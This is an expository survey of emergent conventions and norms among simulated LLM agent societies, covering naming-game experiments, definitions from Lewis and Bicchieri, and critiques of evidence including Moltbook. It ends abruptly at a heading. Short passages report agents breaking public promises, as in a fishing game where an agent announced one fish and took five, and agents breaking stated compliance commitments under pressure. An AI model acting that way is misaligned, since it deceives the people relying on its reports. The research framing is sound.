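# Measuring and reproducing emergent order among language-model agents

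## How language-model societies are built and what is claimed about them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. After training on a very large body of writing, it can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Since about 2023, researchers have placed many copies of such models in simulated towns, markets and social networks to see what the group does. Each participant is an *LLM agent*, a language model that a program calls repeatedly, giving it a role, some memory and a set of possible actions. Some groups settle on a shared word, while others divide labour, punish cheats or pass laws. Researchers call such order *emergent* when it arises from the agents' interactions, with no central authority and no instruction to produce it.

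Whether a given report of emergence is believable depends largely on how the simulation works, and much of that is rather mundane code.

### The simulation loop

A language model by itself remembers nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides an agent into the model, which only supplies text, and a "harness", the ordinary code around it that builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state.

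In each turn, the harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, a description of the character, a selection of the agent's memories and the current state of the world. A piece of code called a parser searches the model's answer for a valid choice and converts it into an action, such as walking to the café or giving away three coins. The program carries out the action, updates the world and adds the event to the memories of the agents who could observe it. Their next prompts contain that event, so one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input.

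An exercise in the textbook puts two baristas and a moody manager in a simulated café, where each turn lasts ten seconds of simulated time. The harness collects what an agent can observe, then ranks its stored memories by the sum of their scores for recency, relevance and importance. The model uses these observations and memories to plan the agent's next action. Every few simulated hours, an extra call condenses recent memories into more general conclusions, which go back into the memory store. The harness also pastes the agent's *persona* into every prompt. This is a short fixed text that gives a name, an age, some traits and a way of life. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that changing a single word in the persona can alter how the agent acts and plans.

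Other simulations implement the loop differently. In the social network of *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), an agent receives a recap of its own activity, a reminder of its persona and a feed of posts, and must post or comment. If six attempts produce neither, the program records the turn as exhausted and leaves the agent unchanged. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026) describes a system with separate prompts for messages and movement at each step, plus fallback rules for answers the parser cannot read. These design decisions affect what an observer will later count as behaviour. For example, an agent that kept reading and never wrote can leave the same record as one whose answers were malformed.

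Chance enters as well. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, a proposed standard for documenting these simulations, describe an agent's action as the product of a sampling procedure, whose output the program may reject and draw again before it maps the result onto an action. The sampling works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the program draws one at random. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, give the usual formula for the probability of token i:

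P(i) = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)

Here wᵢ is the token's score and T is the *temperature*. Suppose the only two options are letters with scores of 2 and 1. The first letter is chosen about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost every time near zero. A very high temperature makes the two letters almost equally likely.

A *run* is one simulation of a group from start to end. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as who meets whom, so the same seed should give the same run. Researchers who report twenty seeds mean twenty independent runs. When the model is on a provider's servers, the seed may not control everything, because the way the provider batches, routes and caches requests can also change an answer. Downes and colleagues want researchers to document this source of variation.

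### What researchers claim to have seen

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) lists earlier simulations of institutions, cooperation, norms and Hobbesian social contracts. Project Sid, a 2024 simulation by the company Altera AI, placed many agents in the video game Minecraft. According to the summary in *Emergence World* (2026), the agents specialised in different roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including a religion.

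Emergence World is a simulated town in which agents talk, work, vote and make laws. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes five such towns that ran for 15 days from the same starting conditions. Four were each populated by a single model, and the fifth had a mix of models. The town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents lost all ten inhabitants within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, though with little violence. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, with conflict and destruction of property towards the end, and three agents survived in the mixed town. These differences are large, but each condition had only one town, so it is unclear how much of them would recur in a second run.

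Some experiments are closer to games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises one by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents decide over twelve rounds how much to give one another. Each agent writes its strategy as a single sentence. The higher-scoring half survives each game, and new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. In an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents came to punish those who had failed to punish a cheat. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly every agent cheating and with agents being punished for punishing cheats.

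### The naming game

The best running example is a much simpler study than any of these. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, May 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play the naming game, which researchers had earlier used to study how human volunteers arrive at shared words.

At each step, the program picks two agents at random from a group, usually of 24. Each agent chooses a name from a list (ten letters in the main version) without seeing the other's choice. If the two names match, both agents gain 100 points; if they differ, both lose 50. There is no reward for agreement across the whole group. Each agent's memory starts empty and holds only its last five interactions, including what it played, what its partner played and how many points resulted.

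In the preprint by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), the agents have no personas and are not told that they belong to a group. The prompt, which appears in the supplement, describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, and the model has to state which letter Player 1 should pick. The model thus advises on the game as an outside observer, and the program treats the advice as a move. The prompt's wording mattered a good deal when Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game with another model. The program shuffles the list of letters for every agent at every interaction, so that no letter benefits from being listed first.

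Every group consisted of copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude-3.5-Sonnet. These models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. The experimenters set the temperature to 0.5 and capped each answer at six tokens, which is enough for a letter but hardly enough for the explanation that the prompt also requests. They checked that the models understood the rules by asking them about payoffs and past moves. Accuracy was nearly always above 80 per cent. Llama 2 was the weakest, particularly at counting its own past choices.

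The first finding is that the agents reached consensus. Early interactions mostly failed, several letters competed for a while, and then one took over. With three of the four models, the group shared a single letter by "population round" 15, while Llama 2 took longer. (A population round is a unit of time that scales with group size. In the team's later work, it equals as many pairwise interactions as there are agents.) In further tests, Llama 3 agents reached consensus in groups of up to 200 and with all 26 letters on the list. Consensus alone is not very surprising, since a simple mathematical model of the naming game, with no language model in it, follows much the same curve.

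Some letters won more often than others, even though all were equally good choices. The models' individual preferences partly explain this. With the whole alphabet available, Llama 3 agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A, and so did their groups. With the ten-letter list, which lacked A, both Llama 3 models still had significant individual preferences, but Llama 2 and Claude had no statistically detectable ones. Groups of Llama 2 agents and groups of Claude agents still favoured certain letters. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*, a tendency of the group to settle on one option more often than its members' separate preferences would predict.

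To isolate the effect, they cut the list to two letters, Q and M. They sampled the first choice of agents with empty memories 10,000 times per model (5,000 for Llama 3) and found no significant preference in any of the four models. Then they let 40 groups of each model play until each group reached consensus.

| Model | First choices for M, empty memory | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
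|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

For the three Llama models, the contrast is hard to attribute to chance. Llama 3 agents leaned very slightly towards Q at the start, yet all 40 of their groups ended on M. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Results also depend on the choice of letters. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y, but split 24 to 16 between F and J, which is well within the range of chance.

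Ashery and colleagues traced the bias, which was absent from the first choice, through the early memories of Llama 3.1 agents. After one successful interaction an agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one failure it switched 97.3 per cent of the time. The two letters were treated alike until the third interaction. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next with a probability of 0.848. When the letters were swapped, so that the agent had played Q and met M, then played M and met Q, it chose Q with a probability of 0.451. The two probabilities would be the same if the labels made no difference. The model's preference therefore depends on the agent's memory, and a test with an empty memory cannot detect it. Repeated encounters then spread the favoured letter through the group.

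The third finding concerns committed minorities. The experimenters started groups in full agreement on one letter and inserted agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. The number needed, shown in the last two columns of the table, ranged from one agent in 48 (2 per cent) to 16 in 24 (67 per cent, a majority). Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q with no committed agents. The favoured letter was harder to dislodge in all three Llama models, but not in Claude. Comparisons between models are rough because there were only ten runs per condition, and only three for Llama 3, whose groups also had 48 members and a shorter memory.

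The experimenters caution that their results depend on the model, the prompt and the particular names used. They still found collective bias when they repeated the test with two other prompt styles and with random strings in place of letters. Critics have since attributed the emergence of conventions to what the models had learned in training. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reject this explanation in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*.

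Their follow-up, by Flint and colleagues, appeared in August 2026 and covered eleven pairs of socially loaded words and four models, three of which the earlier study had not used. Because the agents remember only five interactions, a two-word game has 1,365 possible memories. The team extracted each model's choice probabilities for all of these once and then simulated agents from the stored numbers, which made 1,000 runs per condition feasible. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Given the pair "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically. Group size also affected the outcome. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60 per cent of runs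 with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

### Why it matters whether the reports are true

Flint and colleagues point out that companies and governments already use systems of several interacting LLM agents in finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance. Developers mostly test models one at a time. If collective bias is real and common, these tests cannot detect it, and a trial with ten agents may also miss it before a deployment with a thousand. If one hostile agent in 48 can overturn a shared practice, then compromising a single agent is a serious attack. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a firm's purchasing agent, which has to bargain for a low price but tends to be obliging towards the seller's agent. Neither aim has an explicit score, so nobody can predict what habits many such agents will form together. False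 reports also do harm. An operator who believes that agents reliably develop cooperative norms may leave out necessary rules and monitoring, and one who fears a tipping point that exists only under a certain prompt will spend effort in the wrong place.

### From raw output to the word "emergent"

A simulation directly produces only text. Concluding from that text that "the agents developed a convention" requires several inferences, and the claim fails if any of them fails. The parser has to have recorded choices that the model actually made, not substitutes for answers it could not read. Then somebody has to classify the behaviour, which is trivial for the letter M and much harder for a religion, where the evidence may be a few quoted conversations or another language model's output. The pattern should recur over enough runs to rule out luck. It should also weaken or vanish when the agents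 cannot observe one another, because copies of one model may agree simply because they are copies.

Even a well-supported pattern may not have arisen from the agents' interactions. The prompt may have asked for it, openly or by suggestion, or the model may have reproduced the known result of a famous experiment that the simulation resembles. Other researchers can check this only if the published description is complete enough to rebuild the simulation and the original model is still available. The word "norm" also has to fit the behaviour, and agents that settle on the same letter because it earns points do not yet have a norm that they uphold against those who break it.

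## What counts as emergence and what counts as a norm

Researchers who study groups of LLM agents define "emergence", "convention" and "norm" in several ways, and each definition requires different evidence. They can therefore disagree about whether the agents had a norm even when they describe the same data.

The least demanding definition comes from older research on simulated agents with hand-written rules of behaviour. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) explains that, in this tradition, a norm has emerged once a sufficient fraction of the agents follow it. The required fraction ranges from 35 to 100 per cent, according to Anagnou and Salge. Counting the agents that follow a norm may be enough when the experimenter built them and knows what they started with, but it is not enough for language models, which bring habits from their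 training.

### Emergence

Flint Ashery and colleagues define emergence as coordination across a whole population that is produced by purely local interactions, with no central institution. Applying this definition requires checking what each agent can see, what it is rewarded for and how far the resulting order extends. The naming game qualifies because each agent remembers only its own encounters and is rewarded only for them. The definition also requires that the interactions cause the coordination, which a list of the agents' final letters cannot establish.

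Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a strict definition. Researchers often speak of emergence even when agents earn a reward for universal agreement or all receive information about the state of the group. The team accepts this usage but points out that such experiments cannot test whether global coordination results from purely local incentives.

Many papers don't define emergence. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a clear measure of it. Most described the behaviour qualitatively and reported the most notable instances. One of their examples is Project Sid, where the researchers ran the simulation for a long time and then picked out what looked interesting. In the slides for their paper,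 La Malfa and colleagues call the evidence for emergence "just observational hype". They also question whether such behaviours are emergent or are simply what a powerful general-purpose model does.

The criticism seems right about open-ended simulated towns, but it hardly applies to the naming game, which has both a definition and a measure. The position paper also gives the opposing view that computer scientists could perhaps recognise emergence by watching what happens, as biologists do with flocking and economists do with market crashes. But language models are trained on many descriptions of villages, religions and parliaments, so agents that appear to develop such institutions may be reproducing what was in that text.

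La Malfa and colleagues want a falsifiable definition of emergence, but they develop this proposal less fully than their criticism. They suggest separating behaviour that relates to the agents' given objective, such as a trick for exploiting the reward, from cases where a new objective appears. They connect this to an older distinction between weak emergence, which can be derived from the underlying system, and strong emergence, which needs new laws or assumptions. It is hard to see what in a computer simulation would count as strong emergence. Flint and colleagues derived the outcomes of large naming-game groups from the choice probabilities of single agents, so even collective bias is weakly emergent. Some papers instead call a behaviour emergent if nobody could predict it from the agents and their environment. Under that definition, collective bias would no longer count as emergent once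 someone had calculated it from the agents' choice probabilities.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026), which responds to the position paper, proposes explaining collective behaviour by how a model's training combines with its social situation. Researchers have to separate these two influences to do this, and also to tell a convention from a shared habit.

### Convention

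Philosophers mostly start from the analysis that David Lewis published in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets out in full. Lewis begins with coordination problems. Two friends want to have dinner together and do not mind which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they both choose the same one. When a population faces such a situation again and again, a regularity in its behaviour is a convention if:

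1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone wants full conformity, provided that at most one person is out of step;
5. everyone would want full conformity to some incompatible alternative, if at most one person were out of step with that.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on.

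The payoffs of the naming game satisfy the clauses about preferences, and the experimenters observed that agents conform. Expectations are harder to establish, because the experiment records only choices. Common knowledge seems to be missing. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced a single player or a whole population, every answer described a two-player game, and agents can hardly have common knowledge about a population they do not know exists.

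Few people would conclude that the agents have no convention just because they fail the common-knowledge condition. Ken Binmore and other philosophers reject that condition, and Tyler Burge argued that participants need not realise that their convention has an alternative. Burge imagined an isolated society that believes, for religious reasons, that its language is the only possible one. The language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and its speakers could have learned another with similar effort. Burge's account suits LLM agents better, and it means the researcher reruns the history and looks for different outcomes instead of asking agents what they know.

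Groups can all settle on the same option even when another has an equal payoff. The naming game gives the same payoff for Q as for M, but the Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure, so Q was not a real alternative for them. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution is to arise and to persist. By that standard, M was more of a convention among Claude agents, whose groups were divided, than among Llama 3.1 agents, whose groups all chose it.

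### Norm

In Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) compares with its rivals, people's preference for following a social norm depends on two kinds of expectation. They believe that enough others follow the rule (*empirical expectations*). They also believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and possibly that others will punish them if they do not (*normative expectations*). Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this habit is not a social norm because they would do it whatever their neighbours did.

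Conventions and norms also differ in whether a person can gain by deviating. Somebody who abandons the local sign language loses at once, because nobody understands them. Cheating in a cooperative group may well benefit the cheat, at least while nobody is looking, so the group needs expectations or sanctions to prevent it. In the naming game, agents always do better by matching than by not matching, so the experiment can show a convention but not a norm in Bicchieri's sense. A suitable experiment would reward deviation and separately vary what agents hear about other agents' conduct and about their opinions, to see whether either changes behaviour.

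Other definitions are based on sanctions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines an action as normative when a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it, and counts praise and gossip as sanctions along with punishment. Researchers can look for sanctions in a log without knowing anything about the agents' beliefs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties. Some norms involve no sanctions, and people often comply when nobody could catch them. An observer may also be unable to tell a punishment from an offence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or betrays the other, betrayal is both the offence and the only way to retaliate. The naming game is ambiguous in the same way, because both agents lose points when they fail to match, and nothing identifies one as the offender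 and the other as the enforcer.

### Preference and conformity

Agents may also agree because they shared a preference before any contact, or because they conform, which means that they follow whatever majority they see. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured these two influences separately. They told an agent the opinions of everyone else in its group on a two-sided question and asked which side it supported. If Nₐ of the N agents hold opinion a and N_b hold opinion b, the balance of opinion is m = (Nₐ − N_b)/N, which runs from −1 to 1. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 opinion pairs, the probability that the agent chose a fitted one formula:

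P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The number β measures the strength of conformity, and h measures the model's own leaning towards a. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, the agent chooses a about 69 per cent of the time. If three quarters of the group hold b, it chooses a only 23 per cent of the time, although its own leaning has not changed.

Neither number establishes that a norm exists. An agent may follow the majority because the majority is probably right, or because it anticipates disapproval, and only the second motive resembles a normative expectation. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues that distinguishes the two. Models voted on a question with no correct answer after hearing their peers argue for the other option. They conformed more when the peers supposedly had extra information. They also conformed more when the ballot was named,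 when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same peers. Five of the six models responded to these social pressures. A single model's vote cannot show that a norm exists, though a group of such models might well sustain one.

### A definition for machines

Bicchieri's account refers to beliefs about other people's beliefs, which are difficult to establish in a language model. In November 2026 Anagnou and Salge proposed a definition that does without them. They adapted it from work by Westra and colleagues on animals, where a definition built on human psychology would miss anything that other species do by different means. Machine norms might overlap with human ones only slightly, or not at all. Anagnou and Salge therefore look only at behaviour, and apply three tests:

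- **Regularity.** Variation in the behaviour decreases across the population.
- **Social maintenance.** Agents can influence one another, act as if they have something at stake, and can affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment. If the experimenter removes that power, the pattern should disappear, unless the same community maintained it earlier and its members still follow it.
- **Multiple equilibria.** Repeated runs from similar conditions settle on different patterns.

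When animals all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape, their behaviour fails the test of social maintenance because the landscape explains it. High-frequency trading firms pressure one another to react faster, but every such market ends in the same race for maximum speed, so the race fails the test of multiple equilibria. Pricing algorithms in a study by Calvano and colleagues came closer to passing both tests. They learned to keep prices high and to answer undercutting with temporary price wars, and they arrived at different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

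A model also does not pass if it gives up a correct answer because the prompt lists several invented participants who all gave a wrong one. The participants are lines of text and cannot react. Anagnou and Salge call this an *emulated regularity* because human communities maintained the habit of conforming and the model picked it up from their writing.

They judge that the naming game passes all three tests, though it passes the test for multiple equilibria only weakly because of the collective bias. The verdict also depends on group size. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, every group that reaches consensus chooses the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Above the threshold, the pattern no longer counts as a norm under this definition, even though each agent behaves exactly as before.

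The proposal's tests are useful because other researchers can run them on any system they can intervene in. But because a mismatch loses points, the letter M counts as a norm under these tests, and the difference between convention and norm largely disappears. It seems clearer to keep calling the letter a convention. A rule that every group adopted and harshly enforced would fail the tests, because all runs would end the same way. Anagnou and Salge themselves acknowledge that because the experimenters wrote the points into the prompt, the naming game shows that models can sustain a norm when given a stake, but not which norms they would form without one.

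### Hard cases

Suppose 24 copies of a model choose the same word without ever meeting. The full-alphabet game of Ashery and colleagues comes close to this, since the agents' first choice was overwhelmingly A. A head count would make this a norm. The test of social maintenance rules it out, and so does the strict definition of emergence, because no interaction produced the agreement. Bicchieri's account also rules it out if the agents would have chosen A whatever they believed about others. Lewis's analysis is less clear. The prompt mentions a partner, so an agent may choose A because it expects the partner to find A obvious, and that would satisfy Lewis's clause about expectations even before the agents had any contact. Asking the model to pick a letter with no partner in the prompt would help settle this. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which studied a naming game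 on networks of 16 agents with three neighbours each, checks first-round choices to make sure that a strong initial preference does not explain the result.

Agents can also converge because each reads a global tally, as in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. The program updates one of 50 agents at a time, shows it everyone else's opinion and gives it no memory. The strict definition of emergence excludes the result because the agents receive the state of the whole group. Lewis's analysis also excludes it because the prompt gives them no incentive to agree. Yet the outcome can depend on history. Evenly divided groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70 per cent started with "biological sex classification", runs split between the two, and when 90 per cent did, virtually all runs stayed there. In another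 test, the team added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. After these were removed, the ordinary agents kept the opinion they had adopted. But groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended on renewable energy whatever their initial split.

Only some of these results pass Anagnou and Salge's test of multiple equilibria. The groups that started at 70 per cent pass because similar starting conditions led to different outcomes. A stable opinion does not count if a group never reaches it from similar starting conditions. The experiment would probably fail the requirement of social maintenance in any case, because no agent can reward or punish another.

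In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them. The system then broadcasts the winning norm to all agents, who decide whom to punish. The result counts as a norm under definitions based on sanctions, but it did not emerge in the strict sense.

Agents may also state a rule and not follow it. In the fishing game of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announce their catch before taking it. One GPT-5-nano agent announced one fish and took five, reasoning that this maximised its payout without risking the lake's collapse. In 4,724 of 8,815 broken announcements, the agent's reasoning did not mention the promise. Behavioural definitions exclude a rule that exists only in such announcements. The account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood comes closest to counting such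 a rule as a norm, because it requires only that many members of the group endorse a principle and know that many others do, but it is doubtful that an announcement amounts to endorsement.

Bicchieri's account requires a belief that enough others comply, and that belief may be false. A norm can also affect what people do without producing the conduct it prescribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the Ik, a starving people who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share. An agent that takes five fish and never refers to its promise shows no comparable effect.

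Agents' statements sometimes match their conduct much more closely than this. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed strong or absolute commitment to compliance in every run, and broke it under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. But because all the agents sounded equally committed, their statements could not be used to predict which ones would fail.

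The last case is a pattern that vanishes when newcomers join. None of the definitions strictly excludes it, since they describe what sustains a pattern, not how long it lasts. Bicchieri's account predicts such losses. If a large band of thieves moves into an honest community, people stop expecting honesty and eventually stop practising it, but honesty was a norm there before the thieves came.

Newcomers may also fail to recognise the norm. *Reading the Room* (2026) places a new agent in a community that enforces one rule, such as using a smiley face, while individual members have their own habits, such as writing in lowercase. The community excludes agents for breaking the rule but not for ignoring the habits. Even with a frontier-level model, newcomers' success at following norms varied considerably. If a pattern disappears, researchers therefore cannot tell whether it was a norm unless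 they also record how established members reacted to those who did not follow it.

### A ladder of claims

Rather than argue over a single word, researchers can state which of the following claims their evidence supports.

| Claim | Observation it needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Within a run, the share of agents making the same choice passes a threshold fixed in advance |
| Agreement caused by interaction | Agreement weakens, or falls on another option, when agents cannot observe one another |
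| Dependence on history | Runs from the same starting conditions settle on different options, or a temporary disturbance permanently changes the outcome |
| Persistence through turnover | The pattern survives after newcomers with no memory of it have replaced every original member |
| Enforcement | Agents respond to deviation, and deviation becomes more common when the experimenter prevents them from responding |

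The two-letter naming game supports the claim that interaction caused the agreement, at least for the Llama models. The unanimous results of the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups count against the claim that the outcome depends on history, and the better evidence for that claim comes from Claude. The committed agents in that study do not test turnover, because they never adapt. A test of turnover would replace the ordinary agents one by one with agents with empty memories, until none of the original 24 remained.

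Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, did include turnover, but the new agents learned from the highest scorers. A rise in cooperation could therefore reflect selection of profitable strategies as well as the passing on of a custom.

The rungs do not always come in order. A very large naming-game group can reach agreement through interaction and still end on the same word every time, and agents that vote for a rule can enforce it from the first day, before anybody has joined or left. Each claim therefore needs its own observation. To test whether a sanction works, researchers have to observe how the agent behaves afterward, because Anagnou and Salge warn that it may apologize and promise to change, then carry on as before.

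## Transcript excerpts and the coding of behaviour by language models

Reports of emergent order usually quote the agents, because a few lines of dialogue are easier to follow than a table of frequencies. A genuine excerpt proves that a behaviour occurred at least once. It can therefore refute a claim that agents never behave that way, and it gives other researchers a concrete example of what to count.

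An excerpt does not show how often a behaviour occurs. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, received nearly 43,000 posts a day by the end of January 2026. A kind of post that made up one in 10,000 would still have appeared about four times a day, enough for a steady supply of screenshots. Excerpts are also weak evidence of causes. An agent that writes about sharing food may be following its group's custom, but it could equally be following its persona, a hint in the prompt or a story from its training data. Asking the agent for its reasons does not settle the question, because the answer is more text from the same model.

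### The Valentine's Day party

The best-known example comes from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford placed 25 agents in a small town called Smallville for two simulated days. Document Journal's *Google AI study creates ChatGPT generative agents that simulate artificial human society* (2023) reports that one agent suggested a Valentine's Day party, and the agents then sent out invitations, asked each other to go as dates and debated when to show up. In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, Park says the team designed nothing "at a societal level".

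That is accurate, but the team had written the party into the memory of one agent, Isabella, before the simulation began, so the idea of holding it did not emerge. The simulation could only show whether the news would spread and whether anyone would come. The team had also given another agent, Sam, a plan to run for mayor.

Park's team measured this by asking all 25 agents, at the end of the two days, whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor. When an agent claimed to know, the researchers checked its memory for the conversation where it had heard the news, to rule out an invented answer. The number of agents who knew of Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight. Twelve agents besides Isabella had heard about the party. Five of those twelve came, and several of the others cited schedule conflicts, according to Document Journal.

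These counts are much better evidence than a quoted invitation, because every agent got the same question and the researchers checked the answers against a log. But they all come from one run, so they don't show how much the results would vary. If Isabella had met different people on the first morning, the party might have had two guests or ten. It would also help to know how many agents would have been in the café at that hour without an invitation.

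### Judging by plausibility

The main test in Generative Agents assessed individual agents by having a hundred people rank interview answers by how believable they were. The answers came from the full agents, from versions with parts of the memory system switched off, and from crowdworkers who had watched a replay of an agent's life and then answered in character. On the team's rating scale, the full agents scored 29.9 and the crowdworkers 23.0. Since the agents outscored people, the raters were probably rewarding something other than resemblance to people, such as fluency or close attention to the character's biography.

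*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that use interacting LLM agents to model human social behaviour. Subjective validation was the only primary method in 22 of them, and 15 used no other method at all. "Subjective" covers ratings by judges and informal comparisons, such as remarking that the agents formed echo chambers as people do. Fourteen papers used experts (often the researchers themselves), crowdworkers or language models as judges. Most of the 35 relied on a single run.

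The review concerns whether these simulations resemble human society, which is a separate question from whether order emerged among the agents. A simulation could be a poor model of people and still contain a real convention. But the evidence for both claims is often that somebody watched the agents and recognised something familiar.

Larooij and Törnberg also object that careful comparisons often measure the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate a social network to study its algorithms may check whether the posts read like real ones, although their conclusions depend on how users react to one another. Some researchers defend language models as judges because they do as well as people. Larooij and Törnberg take this as a reason to doubt the human judges, since untrained readers are notoriously bad at recognising machine-written text.

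### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. They appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and screenshots spread around the world.

Many of the screenshots were unreliable even as evidence that an agent had done something once. Li summarises the investigations. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked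 to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

Li then tried to work out which accounts people were prompting. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody prompts should post fairly regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Gaps of exactly four hours give a value of 0, while gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours have the same mean but give a value above 1. Li takes a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent were above 1.

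Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted press attention. The first posts on claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion came from accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but the theme's share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after a 44-hour shutdown, which Li counts as a sign of human involvement. The platform's own instructions to agents suggested the habit of writing about "my human". The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

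The evidence for the timing method is rather weak. Gaps can be irregular because a server failed or an agent woke up and had nothing to post. A person can also tell an agent to play a prophet and then leave it to post on schedule. Neither promotional content nor the owners' account characteristics matched the timing classes, so Li relies mainly on the shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention. But elsewhere Li contradicts this explanation by attributing a jump in regular accounts after the restart to agents that resumed before their owners returned, without needing manual help.

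None of the four themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3 per cent of the classified accounts were in that group. If such accounts were as likely as any others to start a theme, the chance that none of the four themes began with one would be 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent. The leaks and the false screenshots show that people could write as agents and that some did, but they do not show who wrote a particular post, and the timing data cannot either.

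Closer inspection has also found less spread between agents than first appeared. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for text that urged other agents to copy it. After removing a large spam campaign, it found about 2,000 candidate posts by some 400 authors, grouped in clusters. In every cluster one agent or a few had written most of the posts, and when they stopped, new posts soon stopped as well. The clusters had looked like contagion before authors were counted as well as posts. Li found a similar concentration in the comments, where four accounts wrote 32 per cent, nearly all on a single day.

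### Opposite findings from the same platform

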